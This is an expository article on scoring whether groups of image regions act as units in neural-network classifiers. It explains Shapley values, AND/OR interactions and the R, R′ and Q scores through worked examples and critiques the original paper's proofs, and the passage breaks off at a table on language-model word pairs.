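# Faithfulness metrics for coalition explanations of image classifiers

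## Why groups of image regions need a score of their own

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as horse, dog or lorry. The network does too many calculations for anyone to read them as a reason for its answer, so researchers have built methods that identify the parts of the picture on which the answer depends. Most of these methods give each part its own number. A coalition explanation gives one number to a group of parts, such as the patches that make up a horse's head, assuming that the network uses the group as a unit. That assumption can be false, and *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2025) proposes three scores for checking it, written R(i), R′(i) and Q(S).

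### Regions, masks and the Shapley value

Explanation methods in this family usually use the log-odds of the chosen class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the classifier's probability for that class. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to log-odds of 0, about 2.2 and about 4.6. When the classifier is nearly certain, further evidence for the class barely changes the probability but still raises the log-odds. Some researchers, including Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) in *Seeing Through Distractions*, instead use the network's raw class score, taken before the last step that turns scores into probabilities.

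The researcher then divides the image into n regions. The simplest choice is a square grid, such as the grid of 16 × 16 cells that Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2021) used in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*. A common alternative is to use superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes the standard algorithm, SLIC, which clusters pixels using three values for colour and two for position. This reduces thousands of pixels to a few hundred regions whose edges tend to follow the edges of objects.

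To learn what a region contributes, researchers hide it and run the classifier again. They hide it by replacing it with a stand-in value, such as zeros or the fixed reference colour that *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes. The choice of stand-in affects the results. If N is the set of all regions and v(L) is the log-odds when only the regions in L are visible, then v(N) is the log-odds for the full image and v(∅) is the log-odds when every region is hidden.

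The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a cooperative game, turns these outputs into one number per region. Uncover the regions one at a time in a random order and note how much the log-odds change when region i appears. The average of that change over all orders is φ(i):

φ(i) = Σ [ |L|! (n − |L| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(L ∪ {i}) − v(L) ]

The sum runs over every set L of regions that excludes i. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in L come before i in a random order.

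In a hypothetical picture of a horse with two regions, head and body, the log-odds of "horse" are −3 with both hidden, 0 with only the head visible, −2 with only the body visible, and 3 for the full picture. The head adds 3 if it is revealed first and 5 if it is revealed second, so φ(head) is the average, 4. The body adds 1 if it is revealed first and 3 if it is revealed second, so φ(body) = 2. The two values sum to 6, the difference in log-odds between the full picture and the picture with both regions hidden. The values add up in this way for any number of regions, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

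Computing exact values requires v for every possible set of visible regions. With n regions, that takes 2ⁿ runs of the classifier, which is about a thousand for 10 regions and more than a million for 20. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 regions, but a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Sampling only some of the orders reduces the number of runs, but it has limits. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats masking as a communication channel of limited capacity and concludes that, for a fixed number of masked images, it can be possible to recover an explanation at superpixel level but not at pixel level. Anyone who explains an image this way therefore has to group pixels and decide how to group them.

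### How grouping changes the credit

The way an image is divided into regions can change how much credit each part receives, because a group's credit is not always the sum of its members' credits. Suppose a classifier's log-odds for "horse" stay at −3 until every region of the horse is visible, then jump to 3. With two regions, head and body, each gets half of the 6 points. If the head is then split into an eye patch and a muzzle patch, all three regions are equally necessary and each gets 2. The head's total credit has risen from 3 to 4 and the body's has fallen from 3 to 2, although neither the network nor the picture has changed.

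| How the head is divided | Total credit of the head | Credit of the body |
|---|---|---|
| One object part | 3 | 3 |
| 2 patches | 4 | 2 |
| 9 patches | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| 2,000 pixels | 5.997 | 0.003 |

No real classifier needs every pixel, so the bottom row exaggerates the drift, but the drift is real. Under an equal split among necessary regions, the parts of the image that the researcher cuts more finely get a larger share of the credit. The drift comes from regions that work jointly. If each region instead adds a fixed amount whatever else is visible, every way of cutting the image gives the same totals.

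Zheng and colleagues call the mismatch between a group's value and the sum of its members' values a conflict of attributions. They criticize earlier methods for taking the division of the input as given, with no theory of which divisions are meaningful. In practice, the division affects the explanation. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) compares heatmaps made without segmentation, with a rectangular grid, with SLIC superpixels and with segments meant to follow the meaning of the scene, and the four give visibly different pictures of what the classifier used. The paper recommends the last of these, which is its own method, and the evidence in that comparison is how the heatmaps look.

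The size of the conflict depends on how one values a group, and definitions differ more than the shared vocabulary suggests. In the table's first row, the head is a single player, either wholly visible or wholly hidden, and is valued with the ordinary Shapley formula. This gives the merged head a value of 3, one less than the total of 4 for its two patches scored separately. Zhang and colleagues also merge the group into one player, but they compare its value with the value each member has while the rest of the group stays hidden. In this example, an eye patch without the muzzle has a value of 0, so their difference is 3 − 0, a gain of 3 instead of the loss of 1 found by comparing the head with its separately scored patches.

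Zheng, Deng and Zhang instead build their coalition attribution, written here as ψ(S) for a group S, from the joint effects of sets of regions, which they call interactions. They split each joint effect equally among the regions involved, and credit S with its members' shares of the effects that involve every region in S. In the example, the eye and muzzle patches receive two of three equal shares of 6 points. Their total of 4 equals the sum of their separate values, so there is no conflict. If the classifier instead needed the eye and the body but ignored the muzzle, the eye would receive 3 and the muzzle 0, but ψ for the pair would be 0 because no effect involves both patches. The Shapley value of the merged pair would be 3, which equals the sum of the separate values and so shows no conflict.

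So the two ways of valuing a group can give opposite results for the same network. ψ is more useful for judging a grouping, because a conflict under ψ arises only when some effect depends on part of the group without the rest. In the second example, ψ shows that the eye and muzzle make a poor unit.

### Whether a group matters, acts as a unit, or looks right

When an explanation marks a horse's head, we can ask at least three questions: whether the head matters to the prediction, whether its parts act as a unit, and whether a person would find the choice sensible. It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

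Whether a group matters depends on the size of its effect, which can be measured in more than one way. In the two-region example, hiding the body in the full picture lowers the log-odds by 3, while the body's Shapley value, which averages its effect over both orders of adding the regions, is 2. The gap can be much larger. Nagarajan and colleagues study contextual distractors, groups of features that lower the target class's score when added to an otherwise complete picture, even if they raise it when little else is visible. In one setup, they added a red marker to every dog picture, some cat pictures and no bird pictures, so the marker became a sign of "dog" and could count against "cat". They found that Shapley values and other attribution methods often gave such distractors more credit than the least core did. The least core is an alternative rule that limits how far any group's credit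 can fall below what the group achieves alone.

Whether regions act as a unit depends on how their effect arises, not on its size. Suppose two patches of snow each add 3 points to "wolf" whether or not the other is visible. Together they add 6 points, but they don't act as a unit, and a list of two separate patches would describe the network just as well. Now suppose two patches of fur add nothing individually and 0.1 together, in a picture whose log-odds are 8. They act entirely as a unit but hardly affect the prediction. A measure of how much of the regions' effect comes from the group acting together will rank the fur above the snow, so anyone who reads that ranking as a list of what drove the prediction will be wrong.

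The third question concerns plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what a person finds sensible, whereas faithfulness is how well it agrees with what the model computes. Nagarajan and colleagues cite the well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. For this classifier, an explanation that marks the snow is correct although it looks silly. Marking the animal's face would look right but mislead. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) likewise treats fidelity to the model and fit with human understanding as separate, worthwhile aims.

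Looking at an explanation cannot show whether it is faithful, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out in a study of breast MRI scans. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tests the model instead. Deleting pixels in the order given by a heatmap made the predicted class's probability collapse about 2.6 times faster than deleting them at random. This is decent evidence that the highlighted pixels matter, but it doesn't show whether they work together, because a set of independent clues would produce the same collapse.

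Some of this confusion involves the word "faithfulness". *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. The scores R(i), R′(i) and Q(S) test a narrower claim, that the members of a group influence the output through the group as a whole. A coalition can pass that test but fail the broader one, as the two patches of fur do.

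### Where the scores came from

Game theorists had several ways to value players and groups before anyone applied these methods to images. The Banzhaf value, from the study of voting power, averages a player's contribution over every possible set of other players, weighting each set equally. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every order in which the players could join. *The Shapley group value* (2014) values a group by merging its members into one player and averaging what that player adds. The Owen value, which *ShapBPT* (2026) applies to image regions, is for players already divided into teams. Any subset of a player's own team may join, but each other team joins whole or not at all.

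Research on explaining models has addressed the same problem. *groupShapley* (2021) notes that the sum of the Shapley values of a group's features need not equal the group's own Shapley value when it is treated as a single player among other groups. Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021) proposed joint Shapley values, which extend the averaging over arrivals to sets of features that arrive together. Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar proposed in 2023, fits a simplified formula with terms for single features and small groups to the model's outputs, and uses the fitted coefficients to measure the strength of each interaction.

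All of these measure the size of a group's contribution or of its joint effect. None of them measures what share of the members' influence passes through the group as a whole. Without that share, a researcher comparing two candidate groupings cannot directly tell which one the network uses.

The immediate forerunner is the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They describe a face as a feature for detecting people, where the eyes, nose and mouth contribute in combination and not individually. They measure such combinations by the extra reward from merging the parts into one group. They also encountered a problem that shaped the later scores. Positive and negative joint effects inside a group can cancel, so a group with many strong interactions may have a total near zero.

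The first versions of Zheng, Deng and Zhang's paper, circulated in 2023, define coalition attribution but contain no faithfulness scores. R(i), R′(i) and Q(S) first appear in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. Zheng and colleagues report experiments on synthetic data, language, images and the game of Go, and count "consistency with human intuition" among the results that support the scores. Under the distinction drawn above, that consistency is evidence of plausibility. It supports faithfulness only to the extent that the networks group regions the way people do. If a network has learned to combine a hoof with a stretch of fence, a faithful score should be high for that pair even though no annotator would mark it.

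## How the three scores are computed

All three scores are computed from a list of interactions, which breaks the classifier's output down into a separate effect for every possible set of regions. Producing this list takes nearly all the computation, and after that the scores for any group are simple enough to work out by hand.

### Choosing the regions

Like exact Shapley values, the interactions require all 2ⁿ masked images, so n has to be small. In their image experiments, Zheng and colleagues divided each picture into an 8 × 8 grid and picked ten of the 64 cells by hand. Some were neighbouring cells that together showed something recognisable, such as a horse's head, and the others were random. In CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, each cell covers only 4 × 4 pixels.

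Later papers from the same laboratory automate the choice. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the 8 × 8 division for CIFAR-10 but took the ten cells that scored highest under Integrated Gradients. That method rates each part of an input by adding up the output's sensitivity to it along a path from a blank input to the real one. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) used a 5 × 5 grid and took the ten cells where the network's internal activity was strongest on average. Both papers hide a region by replacing its cell in the grid of values from an early layer with a fixed set of numbers, instead of painting over the picture.

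Zhang, Ren and Lou keep the cells outside the chosen ten visible in every masked image, so their v(∅) is the score for an image with ten gaps, not a blank one. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) shows that if some region j is always visible, the AND effect measured for a set T is the effect of T plus the effect of T ∪ {j}. Suppose a classifier responds to an ear, a muzzle and a neck only when all three are present. If the neck is not among the ten, the analysis will record that response as an effect of the ear and muzzle alone. The list therefore describes how the ten regions work together when the rest of the image stays visible.

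### Running the classifier on every masked image

Each added region doubles the number of masked images, and so the number of runs.

| Regions analysed | Runs of the classifier | Time at 10,000 images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 seconds |
| 16 | 65,536 | 7 seconds |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 58 million years |

The last row is the full 8 × 8 grid, which explains why Zheng and colleagues picked ten cells from it. Even a 5 × 5 grid would take 33.6 million runs per picture, which Zhang, Ren and Lou call intractable. To cover the whole grid in one analysis, they merged neighbouring cells into 13 larger regions, which reduced the number of runs to 8,192.

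Running the network is only part of the computation. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which applies the same procedure to ten words of a sentence in a language model, reports a further 30 to 60 seconds of processor time per sentence to turn the 1,024 outputs into interactions. Li and colleagues report 4 to 8 hours for their experiments on image classifiers, which typically average results across 100 pictures. Some algorithms need less computation. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* mentions one, the Sparse Möbius Transform, whose computation grows roughly with nK log n, where K is the number of important interactions. The saving is large only if K is small, which has to be established separately for the network.

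### From outputs to interactions

An AND interaction is an effect that appears only when every region in a set is visible. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) gives the rule for measuring it, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1963. The effect equals the output for the set minus the effects of all its smaller subsets. The effect of the empty set is v(∅).

In the earlier two-region horse example, the log-odds were −3 with both regions hidden, 0 with only the head visible, −2 with only the body visible, and 3 for the full picture. The head's own effect is 0 − (−3) = 3 and the body's is −2 − (−3) = 1. The pair's effect is what the two regions add together beyond their individual effects: 3 − (−3) − 3 − 1 = 2.

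For larger sets, it is easier to use a single formula that works directly from the outputs:

I_and(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) · v_and(L), summed over every set L inside T

Here v_and is the part of the output that AND interactions have to explain, which for now is the whole output. The formula alternately adds and subtracts outputs, a technique called inclusion-exclusion. For a pair, it takes the output with both regions visible, subtracts the output for each region alone, and adds back the output with neither, which gives 3 − 0 − (−2) + (−3) = 2, as before. For three regions, it takes the output with all three visible, subtracts the outputs for the three pairs, adds the outputs for the three single regions, and subtracts the output with none.

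The effects of all the sets inside L, including the empty set, add up to exactly v_and(L). When each effect is replaced by its formula, the output for any smaller set K inside L appears once for every set between K and L, inclusive. If j is a region in L but not in K, these sets form pairs that differ only by j. K's output has opposite signs for the two sets in each pair, so it cancels, and only v_and(L) is left. Li and Zhang cite a proof that no other measure of AND effects has this property. But the property holds for any table of 2ⁿ numbers, even random ones, so a perfect reconstruction is no evidence that the network works by combining those sets.

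An OR interaction is an effect that appears when at least one region in a set is visible. A classifier might, for instance, raise its score for "horse" by the same amount whether it detects one ear or two. The formula is:

I_or(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) · v_or(N ∖ L), summed over every set L inside T

N ∖ L means all the regions except those in L. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* that the OR formula is the AND formula with visible and hidden regions exchanged. An OR effect disappears only when all the regions of T are hidden, so hiding them has an AND effect, and the minus sign turns the resulting loss into a gain.

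Either formula could account for the whole output. If OR interactions alone explain the two-region example, the head has an effect of 3 − (−2) = 5, the body has an effect of 3 − 0 = 3, and the pair has an effect of −2, which corrects for overlap. When only the head is visible, the head and pair effects both apply, giving the correct output of −3 + 5 − 2 = 0.

Allowing both types can shorten the list. With AND interactions alone, the two ears above would take three entries: a gain for each ear and an equal loss for the pair, so that the second ear adds nothing. A single OR interaction does the same work. The procedure therefore divides each output into two parts:

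v_and(L) = ½ v(L) + γ(L)

v_or(L) = ½ v(L) − γ(L)

The two parts sum to v(L) whatever value γ(L) takes. There is one γ for each masked image, so ten regions give 1,024 adjustable numbers and, as Zhang, Ren and Lou count them, 2,048 interaction effects. Li and Zhang choose the γ values that minimise the total size of the effects, regardless of sign:

Σ ( |I_and(T)| + |I_or(T)| ), summed over every non-empty set T

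Statisticians use the same kind of penalty, the lasso, because it tends to set many quantities to exactly zero instead of shrinking them all a little. Here, it is meant to leave a short list of strong interactions. Chen and colleagues justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest adequate explanation is best. This principle is a preference about explanations, and the network's outputs alone do not confirm it.

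The computer starts with every γ at zero, calculates all the interactions, adjusts the γ values to lower their total size, and repeats until the total stops falling noticeably. The classifier's outputs stay the same, so it doesn't have to run again. In the two-region example, the starting point gives half of every AND effect and half of every OR effect, for a total size of (3 + 1 + 2)/2 + (5 + 3 + 2)/2 = 8. Assigning the whole output to AND interactions lowers the total to 6. No split can go lower, because the effects have to add up to the 6-point difference in output between the hidden picture and the full one. Other splits also reach 6, so the minimum does not always identify a single list of interactions.

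Most versions also let the interactions miss each output by a small amount, so that minor fluctuations don't add spurious entries to the list. Li and Zhang suggest a limit of 5% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅). Li and colleagues use 2%, and *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* uses 1%. For the two-region horse, those limits are 0.3, 0.12 and 0.06 points of log-odds.

### The Shapley value as a sum of shares

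A region's Shapley value can be read directly from the list. Writing I(T) for I_and(T) + I_or(T), the net effect of a set,

φ(i) = Σ I(T) / |T|, summed over every set T that contains i

Each interaction's effect is split equally among its members, and a region's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. *Beyond Shapley Values* credits Harsanyi with this result too. Zheng and colleagues prove it for AND and OR interactions together by counting sets of each size, but there is a shorter argument.

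As in the definition of φ(i), the regions are uncovered in a random order. An AND interaction among the regions of T takes effect when the last of them appears. Each of the |T| regions is equally likely to be last, so region i triggers the effect in 1/|T| of the orders and receives I_and(T)/|T| on average. An OR interaction takes effect when the first of its regions appears, and each region is equally likely to be first, so its average share of the effect is again 1/|T|. The output is the sum of all the effects, so φ(i) is the sum of region i's average shares.

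The two-region example confirms this. The AND list gives the head 3 + 2/2 = 4 and the body 1 + 2/2 = 2. The OR list gives the head 5 − 2/2 = 4 and the body 3 − 2/2 = 2. Both results match the values found earlier by averaging over the two orders. Shapley values do not depend on how γ divides the output, but the interactions do. The pair's effect is +2 in the AND list and −2 in the OR list. Any score computed from the interactions therefore also depends on how γ divides the output.

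An effect need not be shared equally among its members. *Beyond Shapley Values* describes a family of rules that use other weights and still distribute the full amount. Zheng and colleagues also derive a version for the Banzhaf value, in which each member of T receives I(T)/2^(|T| − 1). Under that rule, an effect of 6 among three regions gives each region 1.5 and leaves 1.5 unassigned, whereas the Shapley rule gives each region 2.

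### The coalition attribution and the three scores

Suppose someone proposes a group S, such as an ear and a muzzle, as a unit. Every interaction that involves a member of S is of one of two types. A containing interaction includes all of S, possibly with other regions as well. A partial interaction includes some of S but not all. The coalition attribution ψ(S) collects the group's shares of the containing interactions:

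ψ(S) = Σ (|S| / |T|) · I(T), summed over every T that contains all of S

An OR interaction can also be a containing interaction, although any one of its regions is enough to trigger it. The word "unit" therefore covers parts that can stand in for each other as well as parts that must appear together.

The same division splits each member's Shapley value in two. Call the parts C(i), for containing, and P(i), for partial:

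φ(i) = C(i) + P(i)

C(i) = Σ I(T) / |T|, summed over every T that contains all of S

P(i) = Σ I(T) / |T|, summed over every T that contains i but not all of S

C(i) equals ψ(S)/|S| for every member i of S, because each interaction that contains S gives equal shares to all of its members. P(i) can differ between members.

Zheng and colleagues checked this identity on trained networks by computing Shapley values directly and comparing them with C(i) + P(i). The average error ranged from 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ for groups of one to 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ for groups of five. Because the identity holds for any function and any group, errors this small show that the code is right but do not show whether a network uses the groups. Zheng and colleagues, however, present them as proof that the theory is correct.

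The score R(i) compares the sizes of the two parts:

R(i) = |C(i)| / ( |C(i)| + |P(i)| )

It is near 1 when region i's net influence comes almost entirely from containing interactions, and near 0 when it comes almost entirely from partial ones. Absolute values are taken after summing, so positive and negative effects can cancel within C(i) and within P(i).

R′(i) removes the cancellation by ignoring the sign of every effect before adding. Let A(T) = |I_and(T)| + |I_or(T)| be the total size of the effects in set T. Then

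R′(i) = [ Σ A(T) / |T| over every T that contains all of S ] ÷ [ Σ A(T) / |T| over every T that contains i ]

The top line sums region i's shares of the containing interactions, and the bottom line sums its shares of all its interactions. An AND effect of +2 and an OR effect of −2 on the same set would contribute nothing to R(i) but count as 4 in R′(i).

Q(S) does the same for the whole group:

Q(S) = [ Σ (|S| / |T|) · A(T) over every T that contains all of S ] ÷ [ Σ (|T ∩ S| / |T|) · A(T) over every T that contains any of S ]

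T ∩ S is the set of regions that T and S share. If an interaction among four regions includes one member of S, a quarter of its size is added to the denominator. Q(S) is thus the fraction of the group's total involvement in interactions, both positive and negative, that comes from interactions that include all of S.

Zheng and colleagues describe Q(S) in their conference slides as the "significance of the entire coalition". This phrase is easy to misread because Q(S) is a fraction. For example, the two patches of fur discussed earlier would receive the maximum score of 1.

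### A worked example

Suppose a picture has four regions (an ear, a muzzle, a neck and a patch of grass) and the extraction has assigned everything to AND interactions. It has found four of them, and every other effect is zero.

| Interaction T | Effect I(T) | Share per region | Type, for S = {ear, muzzle} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {ear, muzzle, neck} | +6 | +2 | Containing |
| {ear, muzzle} | +2 | +1 | Containing |
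| {ear, grass} | −2 | −1 | Partial |
| {ear} | +1 | +1 | Partial |

The effects add up to 7, so if the log-odds of "horse" are −3 with all four regions hidden, they are 4 for the full picture. Adding each region's shares gives the Shapley values:

- φ(ear) = 2 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 3
- φ(muzzle) = 2 + 1 = 3
- φ(neck) = 2
- φ(grass) = −1

These also add up to 7. The grass counts against "horse", and hiding it alone would raise the log-odds from 4 to 6.

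Now let S be the ear and muzzle. Two interactions contain both of them. The group receives two thirds of the +6 and all of the +2, so

ψ(S) = (2/3) × 6 + (2/2) × 2 = 4 + 2 = 6

Each member's containing part is half of that, so C(ear) = C(muzzle) = 3. The muzzle takes part in no other interaction, so P(muzzle) = 0. The ear takes part in two partial interactions, and P(ear) = −1 + 1 = 0. This gives

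R(ear) = 3 / (3 + 0) = 1

R(muzzle) = 3 / (3 + 0) = 1

Both scores are at the maximum, but for different reasons. The muzzle affects the output only in company with the ear. The ear also has an effect of its own and another with the grass, and its R is 1 only because the shares of these effects, +1 and −1, happen to cancel. R′ counts both at full size:

R′(ear) = (2 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 3/5 = 0.6

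R′(muzzle) = (2 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 1

The top line of Q(S) is the 4 + 2 found for ψ(S), since both containing effects are positive. The bottom line adds the partial interactions. The ear is one of the two regions in {ear, grass}, so half of that effect's size counts, and all of the {ear} effect counts:

Q(S) = (4 + 2) / [ 4 + 2 + (1/2) × 2 + (1/1) × 1 ] = 6/8 = 0.75

A small change can undo the cancellation in R(ear) and move the score in the wrong direction. If the ear had no effect of its own, the +1 would disappear from the list. The ear would then depend more on the muzzle, and R′(ear) would rise from 0.6 to 3/4 = 0.75. But P(ear) would change from 0 to −1, so R(ear) would fall from 1 to 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

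A poorer grouping, {ear, grass}, is contained in only one interaction, the −2. Its coalition attribution is ψ = −2, so as a pair these regions lower the score for "horse". For Q, the top line is 2. The bottom line takes one third of the {ear, muzzle, neck} effect, half of the {ear, muzzle} effect, all of the {ear, grass} effect and all of the {ear} effect, each by size:

Q = 2 / (2 + 1 + 2 + 1) = 2/6 = 0.33

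For the ear, C = −1 and P = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so R(ear) = 1/5 = 0.2, and R′(ear) is also 0.2 because nothing cancels. For the grass, both scores are 1 because the grass has no effect except through the ear. Reporting only the grass's scores would make the pair look like a perfect unit.

For {muzzle, grass}, no interaction contains both regions, so ψ = 0 and the numerator of every score is 0. For example, Q = 0 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0, where the denominator adds the muzzle's shares of 2 and 1 to the grass's share of 1. A score of zero rules out the pairing but doesn't mean the muzzle is unimportant, since its Shapley value is still 3, equal to the ear's.

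These numbers also depend on which regions are analysed, even for the same classifier and picture. If the neck had been left out of the analysis and had stayed visible throughout, the +6 and the +2 would have combined into a single {ear, muzzle} effect of +8. ψ for the ear and muzzle would then be 8 instead of 6, and Q would be 8 / (8 + 1 + 1) = 0.8 instead of 0.75.

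## What follows from the formulas alone

Zheng and colleagues prove several results about ψ, the coalition attribution. Some properties of the scores R(i), R′(i) and Q(S) also follow from their definitions alone, without testing a network on images. These properties take only a few lines to derive, and they limit what anyone can conclude from a high or low score.

### Where the conflict comes from

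The members of S together receive |S| of the |T| equal shares of each containing interaction, which ψ(S) counts, and |T ∩ S| shares of each partial one, which ψ(S) leaves out. Adding up the members' Shapley values therefore gives

Σ φ(i) = ψ(S) + Σ (|T ∩ S| / |T|) · I(T)

where the first sum runs over the regions in S and the last over the partial interactions. Zheng and colleagues prove this identity and take its last term to be the conflict of attributions. If there are no partial interactions, the term is zero and each member's Shapley value is exactly ψ(S)/|S|.

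Equal totals do not imply that a group acts as a unit, and are only weak evidence that it does. In the four-region horse example, the ear and muzzle show no conflict only because the ear's shares of two partial interactions happen to cancel.

The output for the full picture minus the output for the fully masked one equals ψ(S), plus the Shapley values of the regions outside S, plus the partial term. For the horse, that is 6 + (2 − 1) + 0 = 7.

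Zheng and colleagues also tested this second identity on trained networks and found an average error of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ for groups of one. Errors near 10⁻⁷ are about what rounding produces in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use. Like their check on Shapley values, this one tests the code and provides no evidence about image models. It also cannot confirm the value of ψ. In the two-region horse example, ψ for the head and body together is +2 if AND interactions explain the output and −2 if OR interactions do. The partial terms are then 4 and 8 respectively, so both versions give the correct total of 6.

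Adding up the members' Shapley values gives a group value that never conflicts with them. Zheng and colleagues prefer a value that can differ from this sum, together with a formula that accounts for the difference. They argue that a network may really compute some effects from part of a group, and that a value forced to equal the sum cannot reveal those effects. They therefore regard a value that can differ as more faithful. This is a good reason to use ψ for judging groupings, because the plain sum does not show which effects the members share, but it is a weaker reason to call ψ faithful. ψ leaves out the partial interactions by definition, so they necessarily explain the gap between ψ and the sum.

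### The axioms, and one that fails

Supporters of the Shapley value often defend it with axioms, which are properties that any fair division should have. Zheng and colleagues list five for ψ. Anonymity means that renaming the regions changes nothing. Two symmetry axioms require that if two regions, or two groups of equal size, have the same effect in every context, adding either one to a third group produces the same ψ. Additivity requires that if the output is the sum of two functions, ψ is the sum of their attributions. The dummy axiom sets ψ(S) to zero if S contains any region that never changes the output. The 2023 version of the paper required this only if no region in S ever changes the output.

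The proofs assume that the AND–OR split respects each property. For additivity, they assume that the split of a sum is the sum of the splits. That is true under a fixed rule, such as assigning everything to AND interactions. But the actual procedure looks for the list of effects with the smallest total size, and this search does not respect sums. Take two functions of the same two regions, a and b:

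| Visible regions | AND effect of 5 | OR effect of 5 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| b only | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 10 |

For each of the first two functions, the smallest list has a single entry, and ψ({a, b}) = 5. Additivity then requires ψ = 10 for their sum, shown in the last column. But in that column each region adds 5 points whatever else is visible, so the natural list has an effect of 5 for each region and no joint effect, which gives ψ = 0. This list and the one that combines the two single entries both have a total size of 10, so the search criterion does not determine which to use. Using the natural list violates additivity, while using the combined list counts two independent regions as a perfect unit.

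In this example, the search starts with every γ at zero, where there are no joint effects and the total size is already at its minimum of 10, so it will probably end at or near the list of separate effects. If it does, ψ treats independent regions sensibly but violates additivity. ψ is less likely to violate the symmetry and dummy axioms, because at least one list of smallest total size always treats interchangeable regions alike, and at least one always leaves out an idle region. However, the criterion does not guarantee that the search will find such a list.

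### Comparison with the merged player

Zheng and colleagues define a conflict by redrawing the division of the image so that S becomes a single region, and comparing the value of that region with the sum of its members' values. Under the ordinary Shapley formula, the new region's value is that of a merged player, which Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto, in *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values* (2007), study under the name of the Shapley generalized value. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Union Shapley Value*, prove that it gives every AND interaction T that touches S a weight of

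1 / (|T ∖ S| + 1)

where T ∖ S means the regions of T outside S. The merged group takes one share, and each outside region takes another. OR interactions get the same weight. For the ear and muzzle in the horse example, the three ways of valuing the pair give:

| Interaction T | Effect | Sum of Shapley values | ψ(S) | Merged player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {ear, muzzle, neck} | +6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| {ear, muzzle} | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
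| {ear, grass} | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| {ear} | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The merged value of 5 differs from the sum of 6, so there is a conflict under the paper's definition, but not under its formula, where the partial terms cancel. The difference of 1 comes from the containing interaction {ear, muzzle, neck}. The ear and muzzle together receive two of its three shares when separate, but only one of two when merged.

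This is not peculiar to the example. If T includes q regions of S and r regions outside it, merging S changes the group's share of the effect by

1/(r + 1) − q/(q + r) = −r(q − 1) / [(r + 1)(q + r)]

The change is zero if q = 1 or r = 0, so the merged-player conflict comes only from interactions that join at least two members of S to something outside S. When S is a pair, every partial interaction has q = 1 and contributes nothing, so the conflict comes only from interactions that contain the whole pair and extend beyond it. Zheng and colleagues state in their conference slides that the conflict comes from interactions that contain only part of S. That is true of the gap between ψ and the sum, but not of the merged-player conflict when S is a pair.

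Earlier research on grouped features agrees with the merged-player calculation. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) attributes the difference between a group's importance and the sum of its members' importances to higher-order interactions with features in other groups, and proposes using the difference to measure those interactions. *groupShapley* proves that the group's value equals the sum of its members' values if the model is a sum of functions that each use only one group's features and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because *groupShapley* estimates hidden features from the visible ones. If a method instead replaces hidden regions with a fixed value, the first condition is enough.

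A gap between the merged value and the sum therefore shows that several members of the group interact with regions outside it, not that some members have an effect without the rest. ψ is still better for judging whether a group is a unit, although it does not explain the conflict as Zheng and colleagues define it.

### Q as an average of R′

The remaining properties are consequences of the definitions, not findings of the paper. They concern R′(i) and Q(S), and in places R(i).

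Let K be the sum of A(T)/|T| over every T that contains all of S, and let D(i) be the same sum over every T that contains region i. K measures the share that each member draws from the containing interactions, and it is the same for all of them. D(i) measures region i's involvement in interactions of every kind. Then

R′(i) = K / D(i)

Q(S) = |S| · K / Σ D(i), summed over the regions in S

The denominator of Q(S) takes this form because an interaction that includes three members of S appears in three of the D(i). Taking reciprocals shows that 1/Q(S) is the average of 1/R′(i) over the group, so Q(S) is the harmonic mean of the members' R′ scores. For the ear and muzzle, with R′ scores of 0.6 and 1, the harmonic mean is 2 / (1/0.6 + 1/1) = 0.75, which matches the earlier value.

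Q(S) therefore adds no information to a full set of R′ scores. It always lies between the lowest and highest scores, and is closer to the lowest than their ordinary average is. For the ear and grass, the scores of 0.2 and 1 average 0.6, but Q is 0.33. If only one number is reported, Q is safer than the average because one member's high R′ cannot mask another's low one.

The identity also provides a check on published figures. Zheng and colleagues applied the scores to word pairs in BERT-large and LLaMA, two language models that they had trained further to classify the sentiment of film reviews:

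| Word pair and model | R′ of each word | Harmonic mean | Reported Q |
|---|---|---|---|
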